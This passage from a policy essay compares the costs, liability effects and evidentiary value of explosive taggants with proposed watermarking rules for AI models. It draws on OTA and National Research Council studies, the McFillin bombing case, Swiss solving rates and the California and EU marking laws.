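AI laws have largely reversed the order. Article 50 and California's act impose the duty to mark first and leave developers to judge what is feasible. This is easier to justify for ordinary watermarks than it would have been for explosive boosters, because the measured harm is small and a developer can correct it in the next version. Developers can reasonably object that most of the evidence comes from small models and that users will keep copies of a flawed release for years.

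A regulator could ask developers to publish benchmark results for their models with and without the watermark, but checking those results would be harder for outsiders. With OpenMark and OpenStamp, the developer keeps at least part of the unmarked original secret, so independent researchers would have nothing to compare the marked model with. An evaluator could test both versions under a confidentiality agreement, as the Navy laboratory repeated Hercules's tests on Herco, but the developer would have to grant access.

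## What it costs and who pays

The fifth premise is that a mark's benefits exceed its costs. Estimates of the annual cost of identification taggants in 1980 ranged from about $15 million to $700 million, depending on how often manufacturers changed the code, whether they had to tag blasting agents, and what they paid for the chips.

### Three taggant programmes

OTA costed three versions of a national programme, in 1979 dollars.

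| | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the code changes | Every year | Every shift | Every 10,000 pounds of explosive or 2,000 pounds of gunpowder |
| Blasting agents tagged | No | No | Yes |
| Sensors for detection taggants | 800 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Identification taggants alone | $15 million | $25 million | $214 million |
| Detection taggants alone | $22 million | $25 million | $65 million |
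| Both together | $30 million | $45 million | $268 million |

Running both kinds together costs less than the sum of the two because they share labour and equipment.

Blasting agents account for $187 million of the high programme's $268 million cost. Tagging them would have cost only about 5.5 cents a pound, but Americans used 3.4 billion pounds a year. Blasting agents were used in about one bomb in 200 in 1978, so tagging them was a very poor bargain by the standards of the time, though it looks less poor after the Oklahoma City bombing.

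Changing the taggant code more often raises manufacturing costs. At each change, workers have to stop the line and scrape out the hoppers, and the company may lose income from mixed scrap that it would otherwise sell as a cheap explosive. For cap-sensitive explosives, OTA estimated the manufacturer's added costs, excluding the taggants themselves, at 0.3 cents a pound if the code changed once a year, 0.6 cents if it changed every shift, and 4 cents if it changed every 10,000 to 12,000 pounds. Changing the code every shift therefore made traces more precise at little extra cost, but more frequent changes soon became expensive.

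The baseline programme would have raised the price of cap-sensitive explosives by about 12%, or 6 cents on a pound that cost 50 cents. For gunpowder, OTA's summary gives a rise of just under 8%, but its detailed tables give nearly 12% for smokeless powder. The difference seems to come from different starting prices, since 71 cents is 8% of a $9 pound of powder and 12% of a $6 one.

Less than 3 of those 71 cents paid for identification chips. Most of the rest covered record-keeping and markups by distributors and shops. OTA assumed that a shop would need two minutes to record each lot of powder and that an average lot weighed only two pounds.

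### Why the industry's estimate was so high

The Institute of Makers of Explosives told the Senate that identification taggants alone would cost about $700 million a year. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated $214 million for a programme of the same scope. Both estimates included blasting agents, so their inclusion does not explain the difference.

The Institute used 3M's price for chips from its small, labour-intensive pilot plant, which was $200 a pound plus $100 a year to keep each code in a library. For a national programme, 3M planned a new factory and no library fee, and OTA expected chips to cost $55 a pound. The library fee alone made up $291 million of the Institute's total, which implies about 2.9 million codes a year. The Institute also assumed twice the planned amount of chip material, because it applied the 0.05% dose to bare chips, while the planned dose included a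 wax coating that made up half the weight.

The Institute's estimate was too low in other respects, because it left out the cost of changes to the factories, distributors' markups and the government's expenses.

The Aerospace Corporation estimated $48 million for both kinds without blasting agents. This is close to OTA's baseline of $45 million.

Even OTA's estimate of the price of the taggant chips was uncertain. 3M's quotation depended on a firm order for at least two years, and the company would have been the only supplier of a legally required product. OTA thought the government should find a way to control the price, perhaps through a long-term contract.

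### Who would have paid for taggants

OTA assumed that manufacturers would pass their costs on. In the baseline programme, users of explosives would have paid 81% of the total, airline passengers 12% and taxpayers 7%. The passengers' share would have paid for detection sensors at airports.

The effect on most users would have been small. OTA visited mines, quarries and a construction company and estimated that the baseline programme would raise operating costs by 0.03% at an open-pit copper mine, less than 0.2% at an underground coal mine and about 1% on a large dam. A builder with a fixed-price contract might have had to absorb that 1%. Copper producers could not have raised their prices to cover the increase, because they sold at a world price. The copper mine mostly used blasting agents, which the baseline programme left untagged. Tagging those agents could have roughly doubled their price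 and made some of the mine's ore not worth mining.

Explosives makers feared losing customers to ANFO. One told OTA that it had lost 6 million pounds of sales because of a recent 5.4% price rise, and that a rise of 10 cents a pound could send half its packaged slurry business to ANFO. OTA questioned the accuracy and objectivity of such estimates, since other operators said they valued the safety and easy handling of packaged products. It expected no major shift at baseline prices, but accepted that some marginal companies and product lines might disappear. Gunpowder makers might also drop some brands to avoid the cost of starting to tag them. OTA counted the smaller choice as a loss to shooters, but couldn't put a dollar value on it.

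### Taggant prices in the 1990s

By the time of the National Research Council's study, the fine chips cost $326 a pound, nearly six times what OTA had expected. Inflation explains only part of the increase, since American consumer prices had slightly more than doubled. The rest may be because OTA's forecast assumed mass production, while $326 was the list price for ordinary orders. Microtrace said it would cut the price of one medium-sized grade by a third, to $133 a pound, if the United States tagged all its cap-sensitive explosives.

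Taggants add the same cost to each pound of explosive regardless of its price, so they raise the price of cheap explosives by the largest percentage. The fine chips added 16.3 cents a pound, which raised the price of a premium dynamite at $1.50 a pound by 11% and of a blasting agent at 15 cents a pound by 109%. The coarser chips that Switzerland used added 9 cents a pound, or 6% for the dynamite and 60% for the blasting agent. These figures exclude the costs of processing and record-keeping.

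The Council did not calculate a national cost from its prices, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Cap-sensitive explosives made up less than 5% of the 5 billion pounds of explosives produced in 1995, or at most 250 million pounds. Fine chips for that amount would have cost up to $41 million a year and coarse ones up to $22.5 million, before any discount. The Council judged Microtrace's taggant too expensive to justify at the level of bombing the country then faced.

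### The cost per bombing

OTA's figure of $25 million a year for identification taggants comes to about $44,000 for each of the 570 bombings in 1978 that used taggable explosives.

That is the cost of having taggants in the bomb. An extra conviction would have cost much more, because police would have solved some of the cases anyway and failed to solve others even with a list of buyers. If taggants made the difference in one case out of ten, each additional solved case would have cost about $440,000. Old stock and homemade mixtures would have raised the figure.

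The calculation also leaves out the benefits of deterring bombers, linking two attacks through a code, and preventing further bombings through an arrest. It counts every bombing equally, whether the bomb broke a shop window or killed a family.

Property damage alone could not have justified the programme. Those 570 bombings reportedly caused $3.7 million in damage, about a seventh of the programme's annual cost, although OTA thought the true figure was probably higher. The case for taggants depended on the deaths and injuries, and on the possibility of much worse attacks. OTA pointed out that one bomb on an airliner could kill more people than all the bombings in any year on record.

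### What it costs to mark a model

Taggants add to the cost of every pound of explosive, whereas a developer pays once to train a watermark into a model, and further copies cost nothing extra to mark. The cost per copy is therefore tiny for a popular model but could be large for one that a student releases to 50 people.

According to Gloaguen and colleagues, training the mark into a model by the usual imitation procedure takes about 40 million tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running the teacher model alongside adds about two more. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the job takes under two hours and costs about $5. The longer training they tried, with 9 billion tokens, would take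 about 400 hours and cost $1,200 at this size. Even if real training were ten times less efficient, the computing would cost a company very little, and far less than an engineer who knows how to do it.

To test a mark, a developer has to check the model's quality, see how well the mark survives common changes, and measure how often the detector flags human work. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the developer would have to run about 3,000 human texts through the detector without a false alarm, and repeat this for each kind of writing the claim covers. The computing is cheap, but collecting suitable texts takes time. Each new version of the model also needs testing.

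Someone has to pay to run a detector for as long as people may want to check old content. A detector that only counts favoured tokens can run on an ordinary computer, but one like OpenStamp's, which compares a text's probability under two versions of the model, needs a more powerful machine. Keeping one $3-an-hour chip available around the clock would cost about $26,000 a year, many times the cost of adding the mark. A university group whose grant had ended might struggle to pay that.

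Keeping records is cheap if the mark only has to show that AI made the content, but expensive if it has to be traceable to a person. Suppose a hosting platform had to verify the identity of everyone who downloaded gpt-oss-120b, at $1 per check. At 3 million downloads a month, that would cost $36 million a year for a single model. If only one download in ten needed a check, it would still cost $3.6 million a year. Record-keeping accounted for most of the price rise for gunpowder for a similar reason: many people each bought a small amount.

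A platform could run each newly uploaded image model to check whether its pictures carry a disclosure. If this took five minutes on the same $3-an-hour chip, checking 200,000 models would cost about $50,000. Having a person also spend 15 minutes on each, at $40 an hour, would add $2 million. Automated checks could handle the simple cases, but a person would have to decide what to do when a disclosure came only from optional software.

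These estimates are rough because they depend on assumed prices, but the differences between items are large enough to matter. Simple marking is cheap, a permanent public service costs more, and a register of users could cost a great deal.

### How the rules divide the bill

| Item | European rules | Californian rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the mark | The provider of the system; voluntary for a developer that releases only weights | Anyone who produces a publicly accessible system, for images, video and audio |
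| Testing it | The provider | The provider |
| Offering a detector | Signatories to the Code, normally for free | The provider, or another organisation whose tool it links to |
| Keeping records | No general duty to log users | No register of users; notices and reports about known breaches by licensees |
| Checking uploads | Article 50 places no duty on hosting platforms | Platforms may not knowingly offer systems without disclosures from January 2027 |

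In Europe, companies that build services bear most of the expense. If a hundred start-ups build chatbots on the same unmarked model, each has to arrange its own marking. The developer could have trained one watermark into the model for all of them, at a fraction of the combined cost. This was a good economic argument for the draft clause on weights, which was later dropped from the Code. But the watermark might not survive fine-tuning, in which case a start-up that fine-tuned the model might have to mark it again.

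In California, the text of SB 1000 that CalMatters reproduces requires the free verification tool to accept uploaded files and links, and to let other software call it directly. The provider must also collect feedback on how well the tool works.

A small developer can avoid most of this by relying on someone else's tool, but only if the tool can read the developer's disclosures and users can easily reach it through the system's own interface. A file of weights has no interface, and although a link on the download page might be enough, the act does not say so.

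A developer can also save space in the disclosure by linking to a permanent website instead of including the required details. The site then has to stay online even after the developer loses interest in the project, which is a lot to expect of a student.

### Penalties and enforcement

*California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), archived by AGORA, sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for a covered provider, so a developer whose image model lacked disclosures for 30 days could owe $150,000. A defendant who loses also pays the government's legal fees. SB 1000 later added a civil action against providers who falsely present a system as mainly assistive technology.

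AB 853 counts each day of a violation separately for providers, large online platforms, and makers of cameras and recorders, but it does not list hosting platforms. A hosting platform would therefore owe $5,000 per violation, and the statute does not explain what counts as a violation. If each unmarked model counted as one, a platform that knowingly offered 1,000 of them could owe $5 million.

The word "knowingly" also gives platforms a reason not to test the models they host, and the statute doesn't require them to inspect anything. If a platform tests its whole collection, it has to remove the models that fail. Waiting for complaints gives it a better claim to ignorance.

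Prosecutors have limited means to pursue small cases. *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a briefing for senators on AB 853 by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, estimates the state's own costs. The Department of Justice expected to need about $1 million or less for two lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary. The courts could not predict their costs, but put the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, more than twice the penalty for a single violation.

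The Department made that estimate when the act still applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. A team of four might have monitored those companies, but it can't monitor everyone who posts an image model. City attorneys and county counsel can also sue, though they presumably have larger targets. Because penalties build up daily, a company's long-running breach would be worth pursuing.

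European fines can be much larger. Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 50. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Small developers and universities

Explosives makers could recover most of the cost of taggants by raising prices, but developers who release models for free can't. A large company can treat marking its models as part of the cost of promoting its paid services, but a doctoral student who posts an image model alongside a paper has no income from the model to cover that cost.

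The possible penalty might stop that student even if enforcement is very unlikely, and so might the prospect of maintaining disclosures and links for years, though the computing bill would not. The easiest responses are to block visitors from California or not to release the model at all. Other researchers would then lose the chance to examine and build on it, a loss as hard to put in dollars as the shooters' smaller choice of powders.

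A university that offers model weights from its own website might have to check its researchers' uploads as well as mark its own models.

Exempting small developers would spare them the cost, but the exemption would be easy to exploit. An anonymous developer with no income can release a model that millions of people download, and a site that makes fake nudes could use it. A threshold based on downloads would fit the risk better than one based on revenue, although nobody can count privately shared copies. A cheaper way to help would be for the state to pay once for a marking program and verification tool that any developer could use for free, instead of making thousands of people solve the same problem.

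The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, opposed AB 853, arguing that the tools for compliance were not yet widely available or fully developed. It wanted time for the industry to settle on standards, and had published one itself. Explosives makers had also called legislation premature. The objection is stronger for a small developer than for a member of a trade association, because the member can afford to build the tools it needs.

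### Being easier to sue

Taggants might also have cost companies money in court. The National Research Council expected taggants to help bombing victims find someone to sue, because the code identifies the manufacturer and can help identify the sellers. It thought the number of lawsuits might rise as a result. The likely claims were negligence, product liability and strict liability, under which a company engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity can owe damages even if it wasn't careless.

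Winning a lawsuit against a taggant supplier would have been harder. If victims claimed that a taggant had failed, a court might well answer that even a perfect taggant does not stop a bomb from exploding. It would probably also blame the bomber more than the supplier. And once taggants had proved useful against terrorism, judges might be reluctant to hold suppliers responsible.

A taggant could sometimes have helped a manufacturer. OTA noted that after an accident, the code would make it easier to find unexploded material from the same batch. Tests on that material could support or disprove a claim that the explosive was badly made.

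The same may hold for models, but the balance is worse for the developer. A mark shared by every copy can identify the release without identifying the user. Suppose a fraudster uses an open image model to fake a photograph of a damaged car, and an insurer pays the claim. The insurer then runs the picture through the free verification tool and learns who developed the model. If the fraudster has disappeared with the money, the developer is the only party left to sue.

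The developer would have reasonable defences. It did not make the picture or choose its purpose, and the user may have altered the model. Many courts would probably regard the fraud as the real cause of the loss. AB 853's penalty provisions provide for suits by public prosecutors, not victims, but a victim could still try to use the disclosure as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim. The process for licensees might supply more evidence, because a developer that sends a notice within 72 hours of discovering a breach creates a record of what it knew and when.

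A mark could also help clear a developer whose model did not make the picture, but its absence proves little if users can remove it. A false match could bring the developer into a case that has nothing to do with its model.

Developers that comply with a marking rule therefore become easier to sue than those that ignore it. A legislature could correct this by protecting developers of marked models from claims over what other people do with them, but victims like the insurer might then have nobody to recover their losses from.

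## What tracing added to investigations

Police solve some bombings without taggants, so the benefit of a taggant programme is only what it adds. The National Academies judged taggants in gunpowder by this incremental benefit. The standard is hard to apply in the United States because no one could say how many bombings the police were already solving. *An Analysis of the Legal Issues* (Calnan and Taslitz, 1998) reports that the National Research Council's committee could not get arrest or conviction figures from state or federal agencies. The evidence therefore comes mostly from one American prosecution and one set of Swiss statistics.

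### The McFillin case

At about 10 p.m. on 10 May 1979, Nathan Allen and a friend finished work in Maryland and got into Allen's truck. When Allen turned on the lights or the ignition, a bomb exploded, killing him and injuring his friend.

The facts come from a federal appeals court ruling, *United States of America, Appellee, v. James L. Mcfillin, Appellant* (Fourth Circuit, 1981). Allen and James McFillin were uncle and nephew, and also neighbours. McFillin believed his wife was in love with Allen, and she had told him she would leave when the school year ended. Two days before the bombing, McFillin told a neighbour's son that he would like to blow up Allen's house. On the day of the bombing, he argued with Allen in the morning and left home in the late afternoon for long enough to plant or arm a bomb. When he got back, he insisted that his brother leave with him at once for land he owned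 in West Virginia.

Federal agents found pieces of wire at the scene. They later searched McFillin's car with a warrant and found matching wire, along with a notebook in his handwriting that listed the dates and shifts Allen had worked.

The explosive happened to come from one of the pilot programme's tagged batches. All but one of the taggant chips the agents analysed carried the code for Tovex 220 that DuPont made on 2 December 1978 in Martinsburg, West Virginia. Sales records led the agents to Lawrence Jenkins, a registered dealer in the same town, who had sold McFillin two sticks from that batch on 10 March 1979. McFillin told the agents several obvious lies. He also bought more explosives and handed them over, claiming they were the ones he had bought in March.

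Accounts of the case differ on some details. The National Research Council spells the defendant's name "McFillen", but both courts use "McFillin". The Fourth Circuit dates the conviction to 19 December 1980. That cannot be the date of the verdict, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's April 1980 opinion, *United States v. McFillin*, already records that a jury convicted him on 17 December 1979. *Technology Exists To Trace Explosives*, a Washington Post article printed in The Spokesman-Review, also gives December 1979, but it names the dead man as Robert J. Riffe. The courts are the better authority on both names.

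In 1980 OTA reported that the investigators and prosecutors in the only case involving tagged explosives to have reached court had found the taggants very helpful. In 1998 the National Research Council reported that people were still debating how important the taggants had been to the conviction.

The agents had reason to suspect McFillin without taggants, because he had a motive, had made a threat, and kept a record of the victim's shifts. They might have found his purchase by asking dealers near his land, since he bought the explosive in his own name. But that would have shown only that he once owned some Tovex, whereas the chips showed that the bomb contained Tovex from the batch he had bought. No list of names for a pilot batch had more than 68 entries, so it would have been a remarkable coincidence for a man with McFillin's motive and matching wire to be on the list for that batch.

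The taggants therefore strengthened an already strong case. A jury might have convicted the defendant without them, and the Fourth Circuit's account does not support the claim that taggants solved the crime.

### Swiss solving rates

ATF obtained figures from the Swiss police for bombings between 1984 and 1994.

| | Bombings | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taggants recovered | 63 | 28 | 44.4% |
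| No taggants recovered | 191 | 31 | 16.2% |
| All | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |

Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. If the police had been equally likely to solve both kinds of case, a gap this large would occur about four times in a million.

If taggants caused the whole difference, the police would have solved 16.2% of the 63 tagged cases without them, or about 10 instead of 28. Taggants would account for about 18 extra solved cases, fewer than two a year. According to a Swiss factory, chips added 0.13 francs to the cost of each kilogram of explosive. At that price, tagging 4,000 tons a year would have cost a little over $200,000 for each extra solved case, not counting the cost of keeping records.

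But 18 is probably too high, because the tagged cases differed from the others in ways that also affect how easy a crime is to solve. The type of crime may be the most important difference. The National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998) divides the Swiss incidents into 71 safe-breakings and 187 attacks with improvised devices. It says the police solved 31 of the safe-breakings and 23 of the attacks, and it describes all 54 as cases with tagged explosives. That cannot be right, since its own table gives only 28 solved cases with taggants. The 54 are more likely to be all the solved cases, because the same table gives 54 as the overall total. (The figures still don't fit perfectly. The solved cases in the table's two rows add up to 59, and the two types of crime add up to 258 incidents instead of 254.)

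If that reading is correct, the police solved 44% of safe-breakings and 12% of attacks with improvised devices. The type of crime made about as much difference as the presence of taggants. Any estimate of the taggants' effect therefore depends on how many of the 63 tagged cases were safe-breakings, which the Swiss figures do not show. If all were, the police would have been expected to solve about 28 even if taggants were useless, and they solved 28. If half were, the expected number would be about 18, and taggants could account for the other 10.

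Investigators may also have put more effort into the bombings that count as tagged. Specialists from the Zurich laboratory ask to attend large bombings, where they vacuum the crater and sieve the debris. A blown-up letterbox probably gets less attention. The specialists do not always try to analyse taggants, and they treat an explosive as untagged unless they find at least ten chips. A bombing is therefore more likely to count as tagged if it was investigated thoroughly, and a thorough investigation also turns up other clues.

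One arrest can also solve several cases. If a gang broke into six safes with tagged dynamite, arresting its members would add six solved cases to the tagged group, even if police had found them through an informer.

Swiss officials told ATF that the prosecution rate was better in cases with taggants but that there was no cause-and-effect relationship. In 1996 they estimated that taggants had been one item of evidence in about 15 prosecutions since the law took effect, or roughly one a year. This is only an estimate, but it measures the use of taggants more directly than the gap in solving rates does. A fairer comparison would be between safe-breakings with tagged dynamite and safe-breakings with old, untagged dynamite. The Swiss did not keep regular statistics on how well taggants worked, because they had never relied on numbers to justify the programme.

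### Links between crimes and suspects

Taggants can help investigators even when nobody can trace the buyer. If two bombs contain the same code, the same person may have built both. Swiss police told the National Research Council that taggants were useful for connecting serial bombings and identifying stolen explosives.

The strength of such a link depends on how common the code is. Suppose 12 codes are in circulation in equal amounts. Two bombs from the same supply will always match, while two unrelated bombs will match one time in 12. A match therefore multiplies the odds of a common source by 12. That may be enough to persuade two police forces to share information, but it would not be enough to convict anyone.

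Chips may also remain on a suspect's clothes or in his car, home or workplace. The National Research Council considered this a possible benefit of even the least specific coding. The police would need to have a suspect already, but they would not need sales records. The Council also thought taggants would be especially valuable when a bomb left no residue that a chemist could identify.

### Deterrence

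Officials at the Swiss laboratory believed that the combination of strict storage, compulsory training and taggants had a tremendous deterrent effect on theft and bombings. They could not separate the effect of the taggants from that of the other measures, but they attributed the sharp fall in thefts to the storage rules. High-profile bombings stopped after the law came in, but bombings also declined in nearby countries, none of which required taggants. The National Research Council attributed the regional decline to political changes and, to some extent, to licensing, storage and tagging.

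The Council thought it reasonable to suppose that well-publicised taggants would make some bombers more reluctant, but it knew of no evidence that they did. The McFillin case cannot provide any, because taggants can deter only bombers who know about them, and McFillin's lawyers argued that the public generally did not.

### Taggants as evidence in court

McFillin appealed, arguing that the taggants had violated his privacy and that the science behind them was too new to trust. The Fourth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that he had no expectation of privacy in debris in a car park, and that the chips revealed nothing intimate about him, only a purchase he had made in his own name from a licensed dealer.

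McFillin challenged the science under the Frye test, which requires a new scientific technique to have gained general acceptance in its field before a court admits it. The trial judge had heard two experts, both from the bureau that was developing the taggants. One, the programme's manager Gerald Fuller, said that taggants had survived all but one of more than 300 test explosions, and that the exception was an improperly conducted test. He also said that a stray chip might turn up because a little of each batch stays in the factory's machinery and gets into the next, so analysts use statistics to identify the main code. The appeals court concluded that the Frye test did not apply, because scattering coloured particles through an explosive and reading them afterwards involved no new scientific principle.

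Despite this ruling, the National Research Council doubted in 1998 that courts would admit evidence from most of the taggants it reviewed. By then federal courts had replaced Frye with the Daubert test, under which judges consider whether a technique has been adequately tested, peer reviewed and widely accepted, and whether recognised standards govern its use. The Council thought the underlying science was mostly sound but found too little testing and no authoritative standards. Its doubts apply most strongly to newer ideas, such as DNA sequences, that had hardly been used outside the laboratory. The 3M chip had a much better record, and a federal court had already admitted evidence from it. In Switzerland, according to ATF, no defendant had ever challenged taggant evidence.

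A text watermark would probably be harder to use as evidence than the chip was. A juror can see a row of coloured layers through a microscope, but a watermark detector calculates a score, sometimes with a neural network that the developer keeps secret. The defence would want to run the detector on other texts to check its error rate, and a court might reasonably exclude the result if the developer refused to allow this.

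### What investigators of AI misuse lack

Documented cases involving open-weight models suggest that investigators have more trouble finding the person responsible than finding out which model that person used.

Malicious software that uses a language model may have the model's name in its code. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, a program that used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. The team attributed the program, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so its access tokens were a better lead than the name of a model that anyone can download. A month later the security company ESET discovered PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. ESET could name the model at once, but it didn't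 know who had written the ransomware until researchers at New York University came forward and explained that it was their prototype.

Influence operations leave traces in the websites they use. Recorded Future, another security company, reported in 2025 that a Russian network of fake news sites was running altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. By then, researchers had linked the network to a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow, partly through web-hosting records. A watermark in Llama 3 might have confirmed which model the network used but would not have identified him.

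In cases involving abusive images, platforms' reports and seized computers matter more than identifying the model. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using the open image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. The investigation began after Instagram reported his account for allegedly sending such images to a teenager. That August, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nudes. He could name some of the companies but had to list other defendants as unknown, and proving that a site used Stable Diffusion would not have identified its owner.

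Identifying the tool helps more when a company runs it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. The audio-security firm Pindrop concluded that the recording came from the voice service ElevenLabs, which reportedly suspended the account responsible. Other evidence was still important. Telephone records led to the company that had sent the calls, and the man who made the recording told a journalist which political consultant had paid him.

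These few cases are not a representative sample, because the public rarely learns much about unsolved crimes, and a mark might have helped with some of those. It would be most useful where a criminal leaves no account, website or payment to follow. But a mark shared by every copy of a model would then lead investigators only to its developer.

### How much a match is worth

A positive result from a watermark detector is evidence, not proof. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the detector flags marked text than unmarked text:

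likelihood ratio = detection rate / false positive rate

After 300 steps of fine-tuning, the detector in *OpenMarkX* flagged 70% of marked passages at a 5% false positive rate, a ratio of 0.70/0.05 = 14. After 1,500 steps, the detection rate was 37% and the ratio was 7.4. A flag multiplies by this ratio the odds that a text is marked, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds.

Suppose a social network checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 (1%) carry the mark. With the ratio of 14, the detector correctly flags 70 of those and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, so about seven in eight of its flags are false alarms. With the ratio of 7.4, it finds only 37 marked posts for the same 495 false alarms, so 93% of its flags are wrong.

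With a stricter threshold, each flag is more reliable, but the detector misses more marked text. At a 1% false positive rate, it finds 43% of marked passages after 300 steps. It would flag 43 marked posts and 99 unmarked ones, so about 70% of the flags would still be wrong. The detector finds 92% of passages from an unmodified model, but even then slightly more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

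The same detector is more useful when other evidence already points to the marked model. If detectives have good reason to put the probability that a letter came from that model at 50%, a flag with a ratio of 14 raises it to 93%. Several letters from one writer can provide more evidence than one. Two flags would give a ratio of 14 × 14 = 196 if the detector's errors were independent, but they may not be, because a writer whose style falsely triggers the detector once may well do so again.

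A flag is weaker evidence that a particular person wrote a text than that a particular model did. Suppose the police suspect a man who uses the marked model, and one in ten of the other people who might have written the letter use it too. If the suspect wrote the letter with that model, the detector flags it 70% of the time. If someone else wrote it, the chance of a flag is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 5%, or 11.5%. A flag is therefore only about 6 times as likely if the suspect wrote the letter as if someone else did. If he was as likely as not to be guilty before the flag, it raises the probability to about 86%, which still leaves room for reasonable doubt. Even a perfect detector would raise the ratio only to 10, because one in ten of the other possible writers use the model. McFillin's jury had much stronger evidence, since very few people had bought explosive from the batch in the bomb.

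A model's popularity also weakens its mark as evidence that two crimes are linked. If one in five AI-written posts comes from the same model, finding its mark in two posts raises the odds that they share an author by at most a factor of five. A taggant code would be equally weak evidence only if it covered a fifth of the explosives in circulation.

### Benefits that do not depend on finding a culprit

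Marks can be useful even if they never help the police catch anyone.

A developer collecting web pages to train a new model may want to leave out text that other models wrote. If it discarded all 565 flagged items in the example above, it would remove 70 of the 100 marked texts and lose 5% of the unmarked ones, which is a small loss when there is plenty of text. A social network that deleted the same 565 posts would wrongly delete unmarked posts by 495 people. It could more safely use the flags to decide which posts to examine further, or combine them with other signs of spam.

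Researchers could also use marks to estimate how much content comes from open-weight models without having to judge any single text correctly. If none of 10,000 texts were marked, they would expect about 500 false alarms. If they got 565 flags, they could attribute the extra 65 to marked text. Each marked text raises the expected number of flags by 0.65, the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so they would estimate that about 100 texts were marked. Repeating the survey every month would show whether a newly released model was becoming popular with spammers, and its developer could consider that before releasing the next version.

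Such an estimate requires very accurate error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 5.65% of unmarked texts instead of 5%, it would produce the same 565 flags even if none of the texts were marked. The researchers would also need to know how much users had fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning can lower the detection rate, and a rate of 37% instead of 70% would double their estimate to about 200. They could check the false positive rate on text written before the model existed, if that text resembled the text in the survey.

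## What was required instead, and the counterparts for models

A marking rule could satisfy all five premises and still be a poor choice if the same money and political effort would prevent more harm when spent on something else. Governments that did not require identification taggants adopted other controls on explosives, most of which take effect before a bomb goes off.

### A vapour that sensors can find

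In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan American flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Plastic explosives are a particular threat to aircraft because a small amount is enough and their main ingredients give off very little vapour, which makes them hard for sensors to detect. In response, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, drew up the *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), which obliges member states to ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives and their movement across borders. Manufacturers must add one of three listed detection taggants.

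Once the treaty takes effect in a country, owners have three years to use up, mark or destroy any unmarked plastic explosives they already hold. Military and police forces have fifteen years, and they may keep explosives already built into weapons such as shells and missiles.

A commission of 15 to 19 experts follows the technology and recommends changes to the list of substances. A change takes effect unless at least five member states object within 90 days. Members used this procedure to remove one substance in 2002 and to raise the minimum dose of another tenfold in 2005. California's marking law, by contrast, leaves each developer to judge what has become technically feasible.

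The treaty came into force in June 1998. It had 143 parties by April 2010, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' profile of it, *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010). It was adopted far more widely than identification taggants ever were, although this does not show how many bombings it prevented. Countries could agree on it more easily because it covers a narrow class of products and does not require sales records.

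The National Research Council advised against extending detection taggants to most other explosives. The usual taggant would have added 2 cents a pound at the original minimum dose and 20 cents at the dose the treaty now requires, while most commercial explosives cost 10 to 15 cents a pound. Terrorists could also use old stock, homemade mixtures or explosives from a friendly government, none of which would contain the taggant. The Council therefore wanted the United States to invest mainly in sensors that detect unmarked explosives. Detectors that recognise AI-written text without relying on a watermark take the same approach, and they already work well on fully machine-written documents.

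### Licensing buyers and controlling ingredients

The National Research Council advised against requiring identification taggants and recommended stricter control of who could buy explosives. At the time, federal licensing applied only to sales across state lines, and many states let people buy explosives without a background check or a proper identity check. The Council wanted one national standard for all purchases of high explosives. It also wanted the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms to have the power and staff to make sure buyers stored them securely.

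Congress adopted much of this after the attacks of September 2001. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 requires anyone who acquires commercial explosives to hold a federal licence or permit, even for a purchase within their own state, and to pass a background check. The law took full effect in May 2003.

Unlike a taggant, a licence can stop a sale and a locked magazine can stop a theft. Licensing also makes tracing more useful, because the names in the sales records are more likely to be real.

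Neither licences nor taggants in commercial explosives affect someone who makes a bomb from ordinary chemicals. The National Research Council therefore drew up a short list of nine chemicals to consider controlling, with ammonium nitrate the first priority. It chose chemicals that were available in large quantities and that bomb-makers could not easily replace. It left out two common chemicals that met its criteria because restricting chemicals on the list would control them well enough.

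The proposed controls would tighten as the threat grew. In 1998 the Council wanted shops to sell packaged ammonium nitrate fertiliser only in a form that could not detonate, or to check the buyer's identity and record the sale. If bombings became more serious, the identity checks would extend to bulk fertiliser and large purchases of the other chemicals. At the highest level, sellers would need licences and buyers would need permits, or the government would ban some sales.

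Making fertiliser harmless proved difficult. In 1968 an American inventor patented an additive after treated fertiliser did not detonate in tests with small charges. After the Oklahoma City bombing, other researchers repeated the tests with larger charges, and the fertiliser exploded. The Council knew of no additive that worked without spoiling the fertiliser, and noted that people had always found ways to defeat such treatments.

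The European Union restricted sales of several explosive ingredients to the public from 2014. A UK government impact assessment estimated that banning all sales of the listed chemicals to the public above set concentrations would have a net cost of £41.3 million over ten years. Its ranges for net and total costs were the same, so it evidently put no monetary value on preventing bombings. Britain licensed buyers instead of imposing a complete ban.

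### A code on every cartridge

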